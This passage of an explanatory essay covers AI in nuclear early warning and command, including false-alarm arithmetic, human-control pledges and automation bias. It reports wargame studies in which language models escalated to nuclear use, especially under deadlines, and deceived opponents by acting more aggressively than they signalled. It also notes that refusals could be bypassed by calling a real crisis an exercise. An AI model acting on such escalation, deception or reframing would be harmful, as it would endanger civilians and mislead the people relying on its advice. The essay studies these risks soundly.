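A flash war between conventional weapons would not launch nuclear missiles by itself. The patrol systems would run out of ammunition, and people would still have to decide whether to escalate. But they would be deciding in the middle of a war, with more forces on alert, and their expectation that the war would get worse would affect how they interpreted the next alarm.

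### The same alarm in peacetime and in a crisis

The figures in this example are invented. An early-warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of 100,000, or about once every 11 years. The chance that an attack begins in any given hour is 1 in 10 million in peacetime and 1 in 10,000 in a crisis.

| | Peacetime | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in 10 billion hours | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
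| Real alarms | 990 | 990,000 |
| False alarms | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 1% | about 91% |

The general formula for the chance that an alarm is real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the chance of attack. The sensors and their error rates are the same in both columns. The higher *p* alone gives officers good reason to believe an alarm that they should almost certainly dismiss in peacetime.

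People have dismissed false alarms before, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. In an American case from 1979 that Hays mentions, a training tape caused a false warning. Officials held a conference to assess the threat but did not go on to the next conference, which would have prepared a response. This record is less reassuring about a severe crisis, when sensible officers would be much more inclined to believe the same alarm.

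The 91 per cent figure is also only as accurate as the leaders' estimate of *p*. If they put the hourly chance of attack at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1 million, they will think the alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real, but the true figure is 9 per cent. AI could cause this error without affecting the sensors. A fake video, a stray cyber agent or an early convoy of missile transporters could each persuade leaders that an attack was more likely than it was.

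False alarms might also become more common in a crisis, because jamming, cyberattacks and unusual military movements confuse sensors. If false alarms occurred once per 1,000 hours, an alarm would be only 9 per cent likely to be real, even if the leaders had estimated *p* correctly. Officers who relied on the peacetime error rate would be far too confident that an alarm was real.

A second sensor helps much more if its errors are independent of the first's. With two such sensors, false alarms would coincide in only one hour out of 10 billion, so a double alarm would be 99.9 per cent likely to be real even in peacetime. But if one false alarm in 100 had a cause that fooled both sensors, such as a fault in the AI that processes their data, a double alarm in peacetime would be real only about half the time. Hays advises the United States to value resilience over speed partly because automation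 could bypass the sensors that officers need to confirm a warning.

The chance of a false alarm during a two-week crisis is about 1 in 300 at the original rate, but about 29 per cent at a rate of one per 1,000 hours. Much of the danger therefore depends on how the system behaves in conditions its makers have had little chance to test.

### Soldiers spared against nuclear risk

Aguirre also gives a general formula for weighing the soldiers' lives that robots would save against the added risk of nuclear war. Let *N* be the number of soldiers who die in a war between human armies, and let *p* now be the chance that the war leads to a nuclear exchange that kills *M* people. The expected number of deaths is *N* + *pM*. If robots replace the soldiers, no soldiers die, but the chance of a nuclear exchange may rise by *r*. Expected deaths are then (*p* + *r*)*M*, which is higher than before whenever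 *r* is greater than *N*/*M*.

If robots save the lives of 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the gain is cancelled if the robots raise the probability of nuclear war by 50,000 divided by a billion, or 1 in 20,000. That is a rise from 1 per cent to 1.005 per cent, for example. With seven billion deaths, the top of Aguirre's range, a rise of 1 in 140,000 would be enough.

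Conversely, if robots lowered the chance of nuclear war by 1 in 20,000, they would save another 50,000 lives on average. Bogosian might expect such a reduction, since he thought governments would find it easier to settle a clash that had destroyed only machines. Nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of an event that has never happened, so the calculation shows that the effect on the risk of nuclear war matters most, but not whether robots are worth using.

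One of Aguirre's reasons to expect a rise is that states may attack each other more readily with weapons that harm fewer bystanders. If robots led to one extra war, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a nuclear exchange that killed a billion people, that war would kill a million people on average, twenty times as many as the robots spared. This argument is strong for wars that could draw in nuclear-armed states, but it has little bearing on wars between countries that have no nuclear weapons and no allies who would use theirs.

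### AI as a stabiliser

The false-alarm calculation also shows how AI might make nuclear war less likely. If better software cut false alarms from one in 100,000 hours to one in a million, the chance of a false alarm during a two-week crisis would fall from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 3,000. Hays reports that American researchers are exploring ways to use AI to distinguish missiles from space debris and reflected sunlight. He thinks AI could make warnings clearer, which would give officials time to talk longer and with more people.

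Chris McGuire, a former American official who worked on nuclear arms control, said in the podcast that ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* is based on that AI has to be used throughout nuclear command and control, except in the decision to use nuclear weapons, because it would greatly improve early warning and detection. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* also argues for restricted use. It quotes an opponent, the retired American general John Shanahan, who expects AI in nuclear command to be destabilising, particularly because people would be less directly involved in decisions.

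AI could also make governments more confident that they could retaliate. War on the Rocks notes that jam-resistant drones and better cyber defences could make nuclear forces harder to disable. Leaders who expect their weapons to survive have less reason to fire them early.

Some Chinese researchers have made a similar case. The Tsinghua report that raised concerns about retaliation also argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information where rivals do not trust each other, and suggested that AI could help verify disarmament. A researcher at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that more reliable early warning would reduce the chance of misjudgement, according to Saalman.

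These benefits depend partly on how militaries use the time that AI saves. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and AI cuts the analysis from six minutes to one, leaders gain five minutes to think, unless commanders respond by planning to launch five minutes sooner.

Better sensing has a similar problem. A satellite image that shows a rival's missile launchers idle in their usual places reassures the country that took it, but also shows where to aim. The rival cannot be sure how the image will be used, so it could be alarmed by the same improvement that reassures the other country.

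More accurate warnings could also make people less careful. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may create false confidence in the information leaders rely on. With one false alarm per million hours, an alarm in the crisis described above would be 99 per cent likely to be real, and few officers would question it. But there would be only a tenth as many false alarms, so the improvement would still be worthwhile if the claimed error rate were right.

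That condition is easier to meet for detecting launches than for predicting intentions, so the case for AI as a stabiliser is much stronger for detection. Engineers can test whether software distinguishes a missile from sunlight because they have many recordings of both. They cannot test in the same way whether it recognises a government that is about to start a nuclear war, because no nuclear-armed state has ever attacked another with nuclear weapons.

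### AI in nuclear systems by 2026

Hays traces automation in this field to the 1950s, when the United States began building an air defence network in which large computers processed radar data. By the 1970s, American satellites automatically recognised the heat of a missile's exhaust against the background. Machine learning came later, and it is harder to tell how far it has spread.

The United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the most critical points of nuclear decision-making, according to Hays, although Strategic Command has begun exploring how AI could help people decide faster. Scharre and Depp (2026) report that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department has concentrated on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, but it has continued to add AI to the cybersecurity of nuclear command.

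That may change as the United States replaces its old equipment. According to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, Correll described the integration of AI as one part of a huge modernisation effort, alongside new missiles, submarines, bombers and command systems. China and Russia are modernising too. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says all three countries want to fill what they see as gaps in their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons.

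Saalman's survey, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in February 2026, gives a wider picture from open sources:

| Country | Reported uses of AI in nuclear and related systems |
|---|---|
| United States | Diagnostics, maintenance, planning, testing and management of the warhead stockpile |
| China | Missile guidance, radars, early-warning platforms, bombers and simulation |
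| India | Production of nuclear-capable missiles, reconnaissance and management of naval vessels |

There are reasons to be cautious about the table. Saalman draws on technical, media and industry reports as well as official documents, and for some American systems she can say only that AI may have been added. She also includes drones and other equipment that supports nuclear forces without carrying nuclear weapons. China publishes little about how its nuclear command works, and Indian diplomats have refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with her. Even when a radar is reported to use AI, we learn little about how much an officer would rely on it during a crisis.

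AI is reportedly used mostly in a supporting role, to find targets, maintain weapons and tell leaders what is happening. None of the reported uses lets a machine order a nuclear attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will play a larger role in American nuclear forces, starting with early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. Officers would be using those tools when they have the least time to find a mistake.

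## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

A large language model can recommend a response to a crisis as well as tell officers what may be happening, as a warning program does. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models may shape the assessments and options people see, even where people keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Researchers have therefore put models into simulated crises and recorded their choices.

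Two early studies, from 2024, found that language models tended to escalate. Rivera and co-authors ran wargames between invented countries. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated suddenly and in no reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and co-authors compared language models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. That game had no nuclear options, but the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario.

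Two larger studies from 2026 tested newer models. The models regularly used nuclear weapons in one study but almost never recommended using them in the other.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead nuclear-armed states against each other. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army. Both loosely resembled the superpowers of the early Cold War.

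On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (the signal) and chose what it would actually do (the action), which did not have to match the signal.

The models picked from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number, which the models could not see. All-out conventional war was 100, a limited nuclear strike was 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities was 1,000. The two states' actions took effect simultaneously, and the state with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the difference. A lead of five points won the game outright.

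Payne also added random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even a mild threat, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The game told that model about the accident but showed its opponent only the action. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
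|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so 7 per cent means one appearance. Payne calls the second row "tactical use", but it appears to include any action numbered 450 or more. The two threats to destroy cities have higher numbers than a limited strike, so a model that only made such a threat would still be counted as using nuclear weapons. The real rate of nuclear use may therefore have been somewhat lower.

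All-out war was rare, and only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of the accident rule. In one game it had chosen a final warning, the option just below all-out war. In the other it had chosen a series of tactical strikes, and the accident raised this by three steps, the most the rule allowed. Payne describes all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice in some footnotes, but he makes clear in the main text that it was not.

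Eight of the 30 options available to the models were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to where they had been before the crisis, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. A losing model might use less force for a while.

Nuclear threats also did little to make opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

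### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns, while the other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached limited nuclear use or higher in 17 per cent of its appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six games out of eight.

In one game, two states competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

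GPT-5.2's opponents did not predict the change. Gemini forecast a conventional offensive before one of GPT-5.2's nuclear attacks because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it announced.

Payne concludes that testers should vary the time limit, because a model that looks restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another. This is sensible, but his games don't show that deadlines alone caused the change because, as he acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different stories. One briefing warned of an imminent nuclear attack. Another told the models that their enemy wanted to overthrow the government and that they had to consider all options. The contest over minerals is better evidence for the effect of a deadline, since nobody's survival was at stake, but GPT-5.2 played it only twice.

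### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models for single recommendations instead of having them play a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country was making the decision and adding sentences to the text. They gave each of eight models every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

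The escalation scenarios offered five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. In one example, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons and rejected a nuclear first strike as disproportionate.

Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 per cent (Zhipu AI's GLM) of escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. All eight models chose no escalation most often, in 32 to 58 per cent of answers.

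The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore get very different advice. Gemini was the most consistent model, giving the same answer in all five runs on 72 per cent of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

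The rate of nuclear threat or use depended heavily on which country the models advised. Averaged across the models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and just under 10 per cent for the United States. GLM's rate was 55 per cent for North Korea and 13 per cent for the United States, although the situations were otherwise the same.

The framing of the prompt mattered less. When the researchers added that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, the rate rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no statistically significant change for the other five models.

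A model's behaviour in a crisis was also a poor predictor of its advice on other nuclear questions. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it advised against joining arms-control agreements about 70 per cent of the time.

### Why the two studies differ so much

Part of the difference arises because Payne's percentages show the share of games in which a model reached a given level at least once, and his games lasted 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, its chance of using them at least once in 16 turns would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28 per cent.

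Payne's data allow a fairer comparison with the benchmark. Two models made a choice on each of the 329 turns. Leaving out the last turn of each of the 21 games gives 2 × (329 − 21) = 616 choices. Of these, 268 were at a nuclear level, and 28 were at the level of limited nuclear use or higher.

| Share of individual choices | Payne's tournament | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threat or use | about 44% | 8 to 23%, depending on the model |
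| Nuclear use | about 5% | less than 2% |

The 5 per cent includes threats to destroy cities, which makes it too high, and leaves out final turns, which probably makes it too low. Even if every model had reached that level on every final turn, the figure would be about 11 per cent. The tournament was still more warlike than the benchmark, but by much less than the figures of 64 to 86 per cent of appearances suggest.

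The rules probably explain much of the remaining difference. Payne's models were playing to win, and the side that took more forceful action gained territory. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but victory did not depend on how many people died. Each move also affected the next, so a threat by one side gave the other a reason to respond. In the benchmark, a model had no opponent or score and could lose nothing by recommending restraint.

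A third study combined the benchmark's single decision with the tournament's aim of winning. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha in the last round of a game. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would destroy its opponent and win the game with no risk of retaliation. In the prompt, Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

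All three studies tested GPT-5.2. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in less than 0.01 per cent of escalation answers. In Touchent's game, with prompts in English, it launched in all 90 runs, including 30 in which Alpha was about to win anyway. In Payne's tournament, its behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. A launch rate for GPT-5.2 is therefore almost meaningless without a description of the task.

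### Misalignment, imitation or good play?

Much of the escalation was good play, because a model in Payne's game that made concessions while its opponent attacked would lose territory. When Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, its briefing had said that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. A human who wanted to win might have made the same choice. If the person running the game wants the model to win, a model that wins is aligned with that person's intention.

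The same behaviour could be misaligned in a real defence ministry. A government that asks for a plan to win a crisis also wants its cities to survive, even if it doesn't say so. A model that pursued victory and ignored this would have a similar fault to the strike planner, whose score left out the harm from wrong strikes. A language model at least has a chance of inferring what the request leaves out, because it has learned from a great deal of writing about what people value. In Touchent's game, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when the two sides were level or Alpha was ahead, even though launching guaranteed victory and the prompt gave no moral reason to hold back. But when Alpha was losing, it launched in 90 per cent of runs.

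Good play cannot explain all the results, because some changed when the rules did not. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an English prompt in which Alpha was already winning. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English, 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese, and 40 per cent when given no instruction about language. The instruction to reason in English therefore more than doubled the launch rate, even though the prompt was already in English.

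This suggests that the models partly imitate the writing they learned from. Touchent's explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons pays more attention to their victims. In Japanese, the Claude models often raised moral costs that the prompt had not mentioned. However, Touchent could not inspect the training data, and none of the models referred to Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The effect also appeared in only four of the nine models, while the other five launched in most runs regardless of language.

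Payne similarly suggests that the models may have learned their readiness to use tactical nuclear weapons from Cold War strategists, many of whom wrote about such weapons as usable. His briefings could also have encouraged imitation, since they described one leader as cautious and intellectual and the other as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. But every model played both leaders, and the differences between the models persisted.

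The differences between countries in the benchmark could also be imitation. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling such differences bias, because countries have different nuclear policies, so different advice might be appropriate. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

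Payne's account of GPT-5.2 is closer to the kind of misalignment that worries alignment researchers. He suspects that the model's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people judge helpful and harmless. He thinks this training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but did not rule escalation out, and that a deadline could overcome the reluctance. If he is right, the failure would resemble goal misgeneralisation. Some restraint survived in the game that ended in all-out war, where GPT-5.2 specified military targets for its tactical strikes and tried to avoid population centres. Payne has no access to OpenAI's training methods, so he cannot test his explanation against others.

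The models also deceived each other. At low levels of force, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, which helped it build a reputation for honesty. At middle levels, between 200 and 500 on Payne's scale, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled. This took some ability to predict what an opponent would believe, which is part of strategic awareness. But the results are weak evidence about power-seeking, because the game encouraged bluffing by having models choose a signal and an action separately, and it gave them no way to resist the people running it or gain power outside it.

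The simulations' rules and the models' training text together seem enough to explain most of the escalation, without any hidden goal of starting a war. This is only partly reassuring, since an AI adviser with no such goal could still recommend a nuclear threat because someone asked it how to win.

### From simulations to real advice

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the task they gave the models, so their results cannot show whether the models were more warlike than human leaders would have been. Lamparth and co-authors did compare models with people, but the comparison was not about nuclear weapons.

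Neither study tested a system as an armed force would use it, with its own instructions, documents and software tools. Jensen and colleagues note that these could change a model's behaviour. Nobody had to act on the models' advice, so the studies do not show how officers would respond to it.

Payne says that 21 games are too few to give all his findings firm statistical support. The benchmark has far more answers, but they come from a limited set of scenarios written by two authors, and its fixed options leave out much of real diplomacy. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. In those answers, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

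Models may also behave differently when a crisis looks real. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike. A model that launches freely in a game might therefore refuse to help in an actual crisis. But a planner could get around a refusal by calling the crisis an exercise, which armed forces run regularly.

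The models in these studies are no longer the newest. OpenAI, for example, has since released GPT-5.6 Sol. Touchent's later study included newer Claude and Gemini models than Payne's, but it does not suggest that newer models are reliably more cautious. When the two sides were evenly matched and the prompt was in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company and generation, launched in 93 per cent of runs.

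## Whether human control of nuclear decisions removes the danger

Researchers let language models choose nuclear options in the simulated crises, but there is no public evidence that any government has given a language model the power to launch a real weapon. One could therefore object that a misaligned system cannot start a nuclear war if only people can order a nuclear attack.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* bases the objection on leaders' desire to keep control. Authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to let anyone or anything else make their most important decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a nuclear launch. The essay accepts that armed forces are spending billions of dollars on AI, but argues that they are not using it in nuclear decisions.

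Chris McGuire's experience at the White House in mid-2021 supports this. He told ChinaTalk that he suggested a public promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials found the idea strange and wondered why anyone would want to do such a thing. If he remembers correctly, the promise that followed was only a small concession for them.

### What seven states have promised

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements.

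| State | Statement | What people will control |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States | Report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| China | Joint affirmation with the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
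| Russia | Report to the same treaty conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| India | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use |

The word "informing" makes the British, French and American promises much broader than the others. They could cover the officers who check a warning before it reaches the president. The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 affirmed only "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A state could keep that promise even if software detected the attack, assessed it and recommended a response, as long as a person gave the order.

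None of these statements is a treaty. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't even call the Biden–Xi statement an agreement. The two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. He still counted that as a success by the standards of American arms control diplomacy with China.

The United States has also put a version of the principle into law. In the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The law does not bind other countries. The requirement also applies to how a decision is carried out, so it offers little protection if the president based the decision on a false warning.

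Governments do not agree on what human control means. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it doesn't need their approval to fire. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control", while Russia opposes using that phrase in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. Chinese experts have begun to define the term, but their American counterparts do not use it, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025).

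The lack of definitions matters most when an armed force wants to add a new program. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) describes a workshop whose participants knew of no process or measure for judging whether such an addition would undermine the promises. The Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

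### The United Nations votes

In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly tried to make the promises more specific. Its resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" about using nuclear weapons.

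The resolution, which demanded human control, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. They include four of the seven states that had promised human control. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

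This doesn't show that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons, since they may object more to outside scrutiny of their nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's complaint that a broader resolution on military AI might lead to a "global governance regime" with central control of the technology. The General Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so a vote in favour would not have bound anyone.

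The rules are looser for conventional weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Arab News notes that it does not require human control in real time. An American weapon could therefore comply with the directive and still attack a rival's ship without anyone approving the shot. In September 2026, 128 states in Geneva agreed on a non-binding text that would prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or are designed to target people, and would require human supervision of the rest. The United States and Russia still oppose negotiations on a binding treaty.

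### Perimeter and the meaning of control

The Soviet Perimeter system is a hard case for any definition of human control because it would launch almost automatically if it detected an attack and lost contact with the Kremlin. It was meant to prevent an enemy from escaping retaliation by killing the Soviet leaders first.

Officers had to switch the system on, and a few operators remained involved in the launch, so Russia could say that human judgement plays a decisive role in such a system. But the officers would decide to switch it on before they knew whether an attack would come. If the sensors were wrong and a fault had cut the link to Moscow, the operators would have nobody to ask.

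Perimeter could also have made human decisions safer. A leader who expects retaliation to follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so he can wait for the first explosion. Automating the last step might therefore give people more time to make earlier decisions. Whether that benefit is worth the risk depends on how often the sensors and the link could fail together, for example because of a cyberattack on both.

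The ChinaTalk panel discussed why Russia might need an automated nuclear chain of command even though the United States does not. A government might want such a system because it fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, a motive that AI Frontiers' argument about jealous rulers leaves out. A ruler who shares none of his power while he is alive might still want a machine to act after his death.

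### Automation as a threat

Governments might also want to reduce human control to make their threats more believable. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argued in 2025 that automated nuclear threats may be more credible than threats a person would have to carry out.

Ordinary nuclear threats can be hard to believe. Suppose one state promises to use nuclear weapons if a nuclear-armed rival seizes an ally's territory. Carrying out the threat would invite the destruction of the first state's own cities, so the rival may expect that state's leader to back down. If a machine would respond automatically, the rival can no longer rely on the leader's fear.

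In an invented example, the rival values the territory at 1 and counts nuclear retaliation as a loss of 100. If it believes the probability of retaliation is *p*, seizing the territory is worthwhile when 1 − *p* is greater than 100*p*, that is, when *p* is below about 1 per cent. The rival would therefore not be deterred by a threat it thought had a half per cent chance of being carried out, but a machine that retaliated one time in fifty would deter it.

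But the machine can also launch by mistake when there is no invasion. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so each year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 30 years would be about 3 per cent. The government would accept this risk for as long as it relied on the threat.

There are practical obstacles too. The rival has to believe that the machine exists, is switched on and would not wait for a human order. This is hard to demonstrate, and claiming it would contradict a public promise of human control. The rival would also know that a leader could switch the machine off at the last moment. The incentive exists, but the seven states would have to abandon or weaken their promises to act on it openly.

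### What Stanislav Petrov knew

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker that received reports from Oko, the Soviet early-warning system. According to Arab News, Oko reported the launch of five American intercontinental missiles. Petrov broke protocol by refusing to report the alert as a confirmed attack, because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

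Other accounts of that night commonly add that he also had doubts because the system was new and he did not fully trust it, and because ground-based radar had not confirmed any missiles.

Suppose that software had already combined the satellite and radar data, and that Petrov's screen had shown only the words "attack under way, 90 per cent". He would not have known how many missiles the satellites had reported, or that the radars had detected nothing. The program might have taken the lack of radar detections into account, but Petrov could not have seen how much weight it received. He would still have distrusted the new equipment, but that would have given him no particular reason to think that this alarm was false.

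Combining the evidence would not necessarily have made things worse. A well-designed program that accounted for the radars having detected nothing might have put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, and the outcome would have depended less on who was on duty. The danger comes from hiding the disagreement between the sensors, which designers could avoid by showing the number of missiles and each sensor's report next to the combined estimate.

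Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm was his assumption that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles. That reason would be weaker today, even if he could see the number of missiles. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes the American defence official Elbridge Colby, who said in August 2026 that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options". An officer in a rival country who knew this would have less reason to dismiss a small attack as implausible.

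Petrov told the BBC thirty years later that if he had reported an attack to his superiors, "nobody would have said a word against it". This part of his account counts most strongly against the objection that human control removes the danger, because if a different officer had passed on the warning and Soviet leaders had then ordered a launch, humans would still have controlled the decision.

### Automation bias

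Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Petrov resisted it, but the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 did not, partly because their training taught them to trust the system. The Federation of American Scientists lists automation bias among the hazards the United States needs to manage as it adds AI to its nuclear forces.

One cause is cognitive offloading, the term Kahn (2025) uses in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* for handing mental work to a tool. This is often sensible, since checking everything would defeat the purpose of having the tool. But an officer who stops practising the work may lose the ability to notice the tool's errors, and a more accurate tool gives him fewer errors to learn from.

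The number of false warnings that people act on depends on how many the system produces and what share of them people believe:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in ten years | 20 | 2 |
| Share that officers believe | 5% | 50% |
| False alarms that officers believe | 1 | 1 |

In this invented example, engineers made the system ten times more reliable, but officers became ten times more likely to believe its false alarms, so the danger is the same. If officers believed 20 per cent of the new system's false alarms, the danger would fall by more than half. Better software is therefore still worth having if trust rises more slowly than reliability.

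Having several people review an alarm adds less protection than it appears to if they all trust the same source. Suppose three officers review an alarm in turn, and each would believe one false alarm in five. If they check it independently, all three will be fooled by one false alarm in 125. If the second and third accept the first officer's report, as Petrov thought his superiors would have done, all three will be fooled by one in five.

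AI can shrink the human role in conventional warfare. According to Arab News, AI reportedly helped Israeli analysts go from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. Reviewing 100 targets in a ten-hour day would leave an average of six minutes for each. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

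The comparison with nuclear warnings is imperfect. An officer in an early-warning bunker does not approve 100 attacks a day, so he is less likely to approve one out of habit, and he knows what is at stake. But he may face his first serious alarm after years of quiet shifts, with no experience of how the software fails under attack.

Even a careful person can only choose among the options they are given. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that an AI's request for someone to approve or veto a strike comes far too late in the process. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* similarly warns that these tools can cause unintended escalation while a person remains formally in control. If a planning tool gives a president three ways to attack and no option to wait, he can still refuse all three, but he has only minutes to think of an alternative himself.

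Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, makes the same complaint about systems that governments describe as human-controlled. In Sisson and others' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, he writes that the human role is often reduced to formal approval or symbolic oversight. He wants governments to be able to demonstrate that the control is real. They could, for example, insert false alarms into exercises without warning the officers and count how many they catch.

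Making officers more suspicious of computers does not always prevent mistakes. On the USS *Vincennes*, the computer had the right data, but the crew believed something else. Officers need to know when a system is likely to be wrong. This is hard with AI because it is difficult to see how such a system reaches its conclusions, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains.

### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

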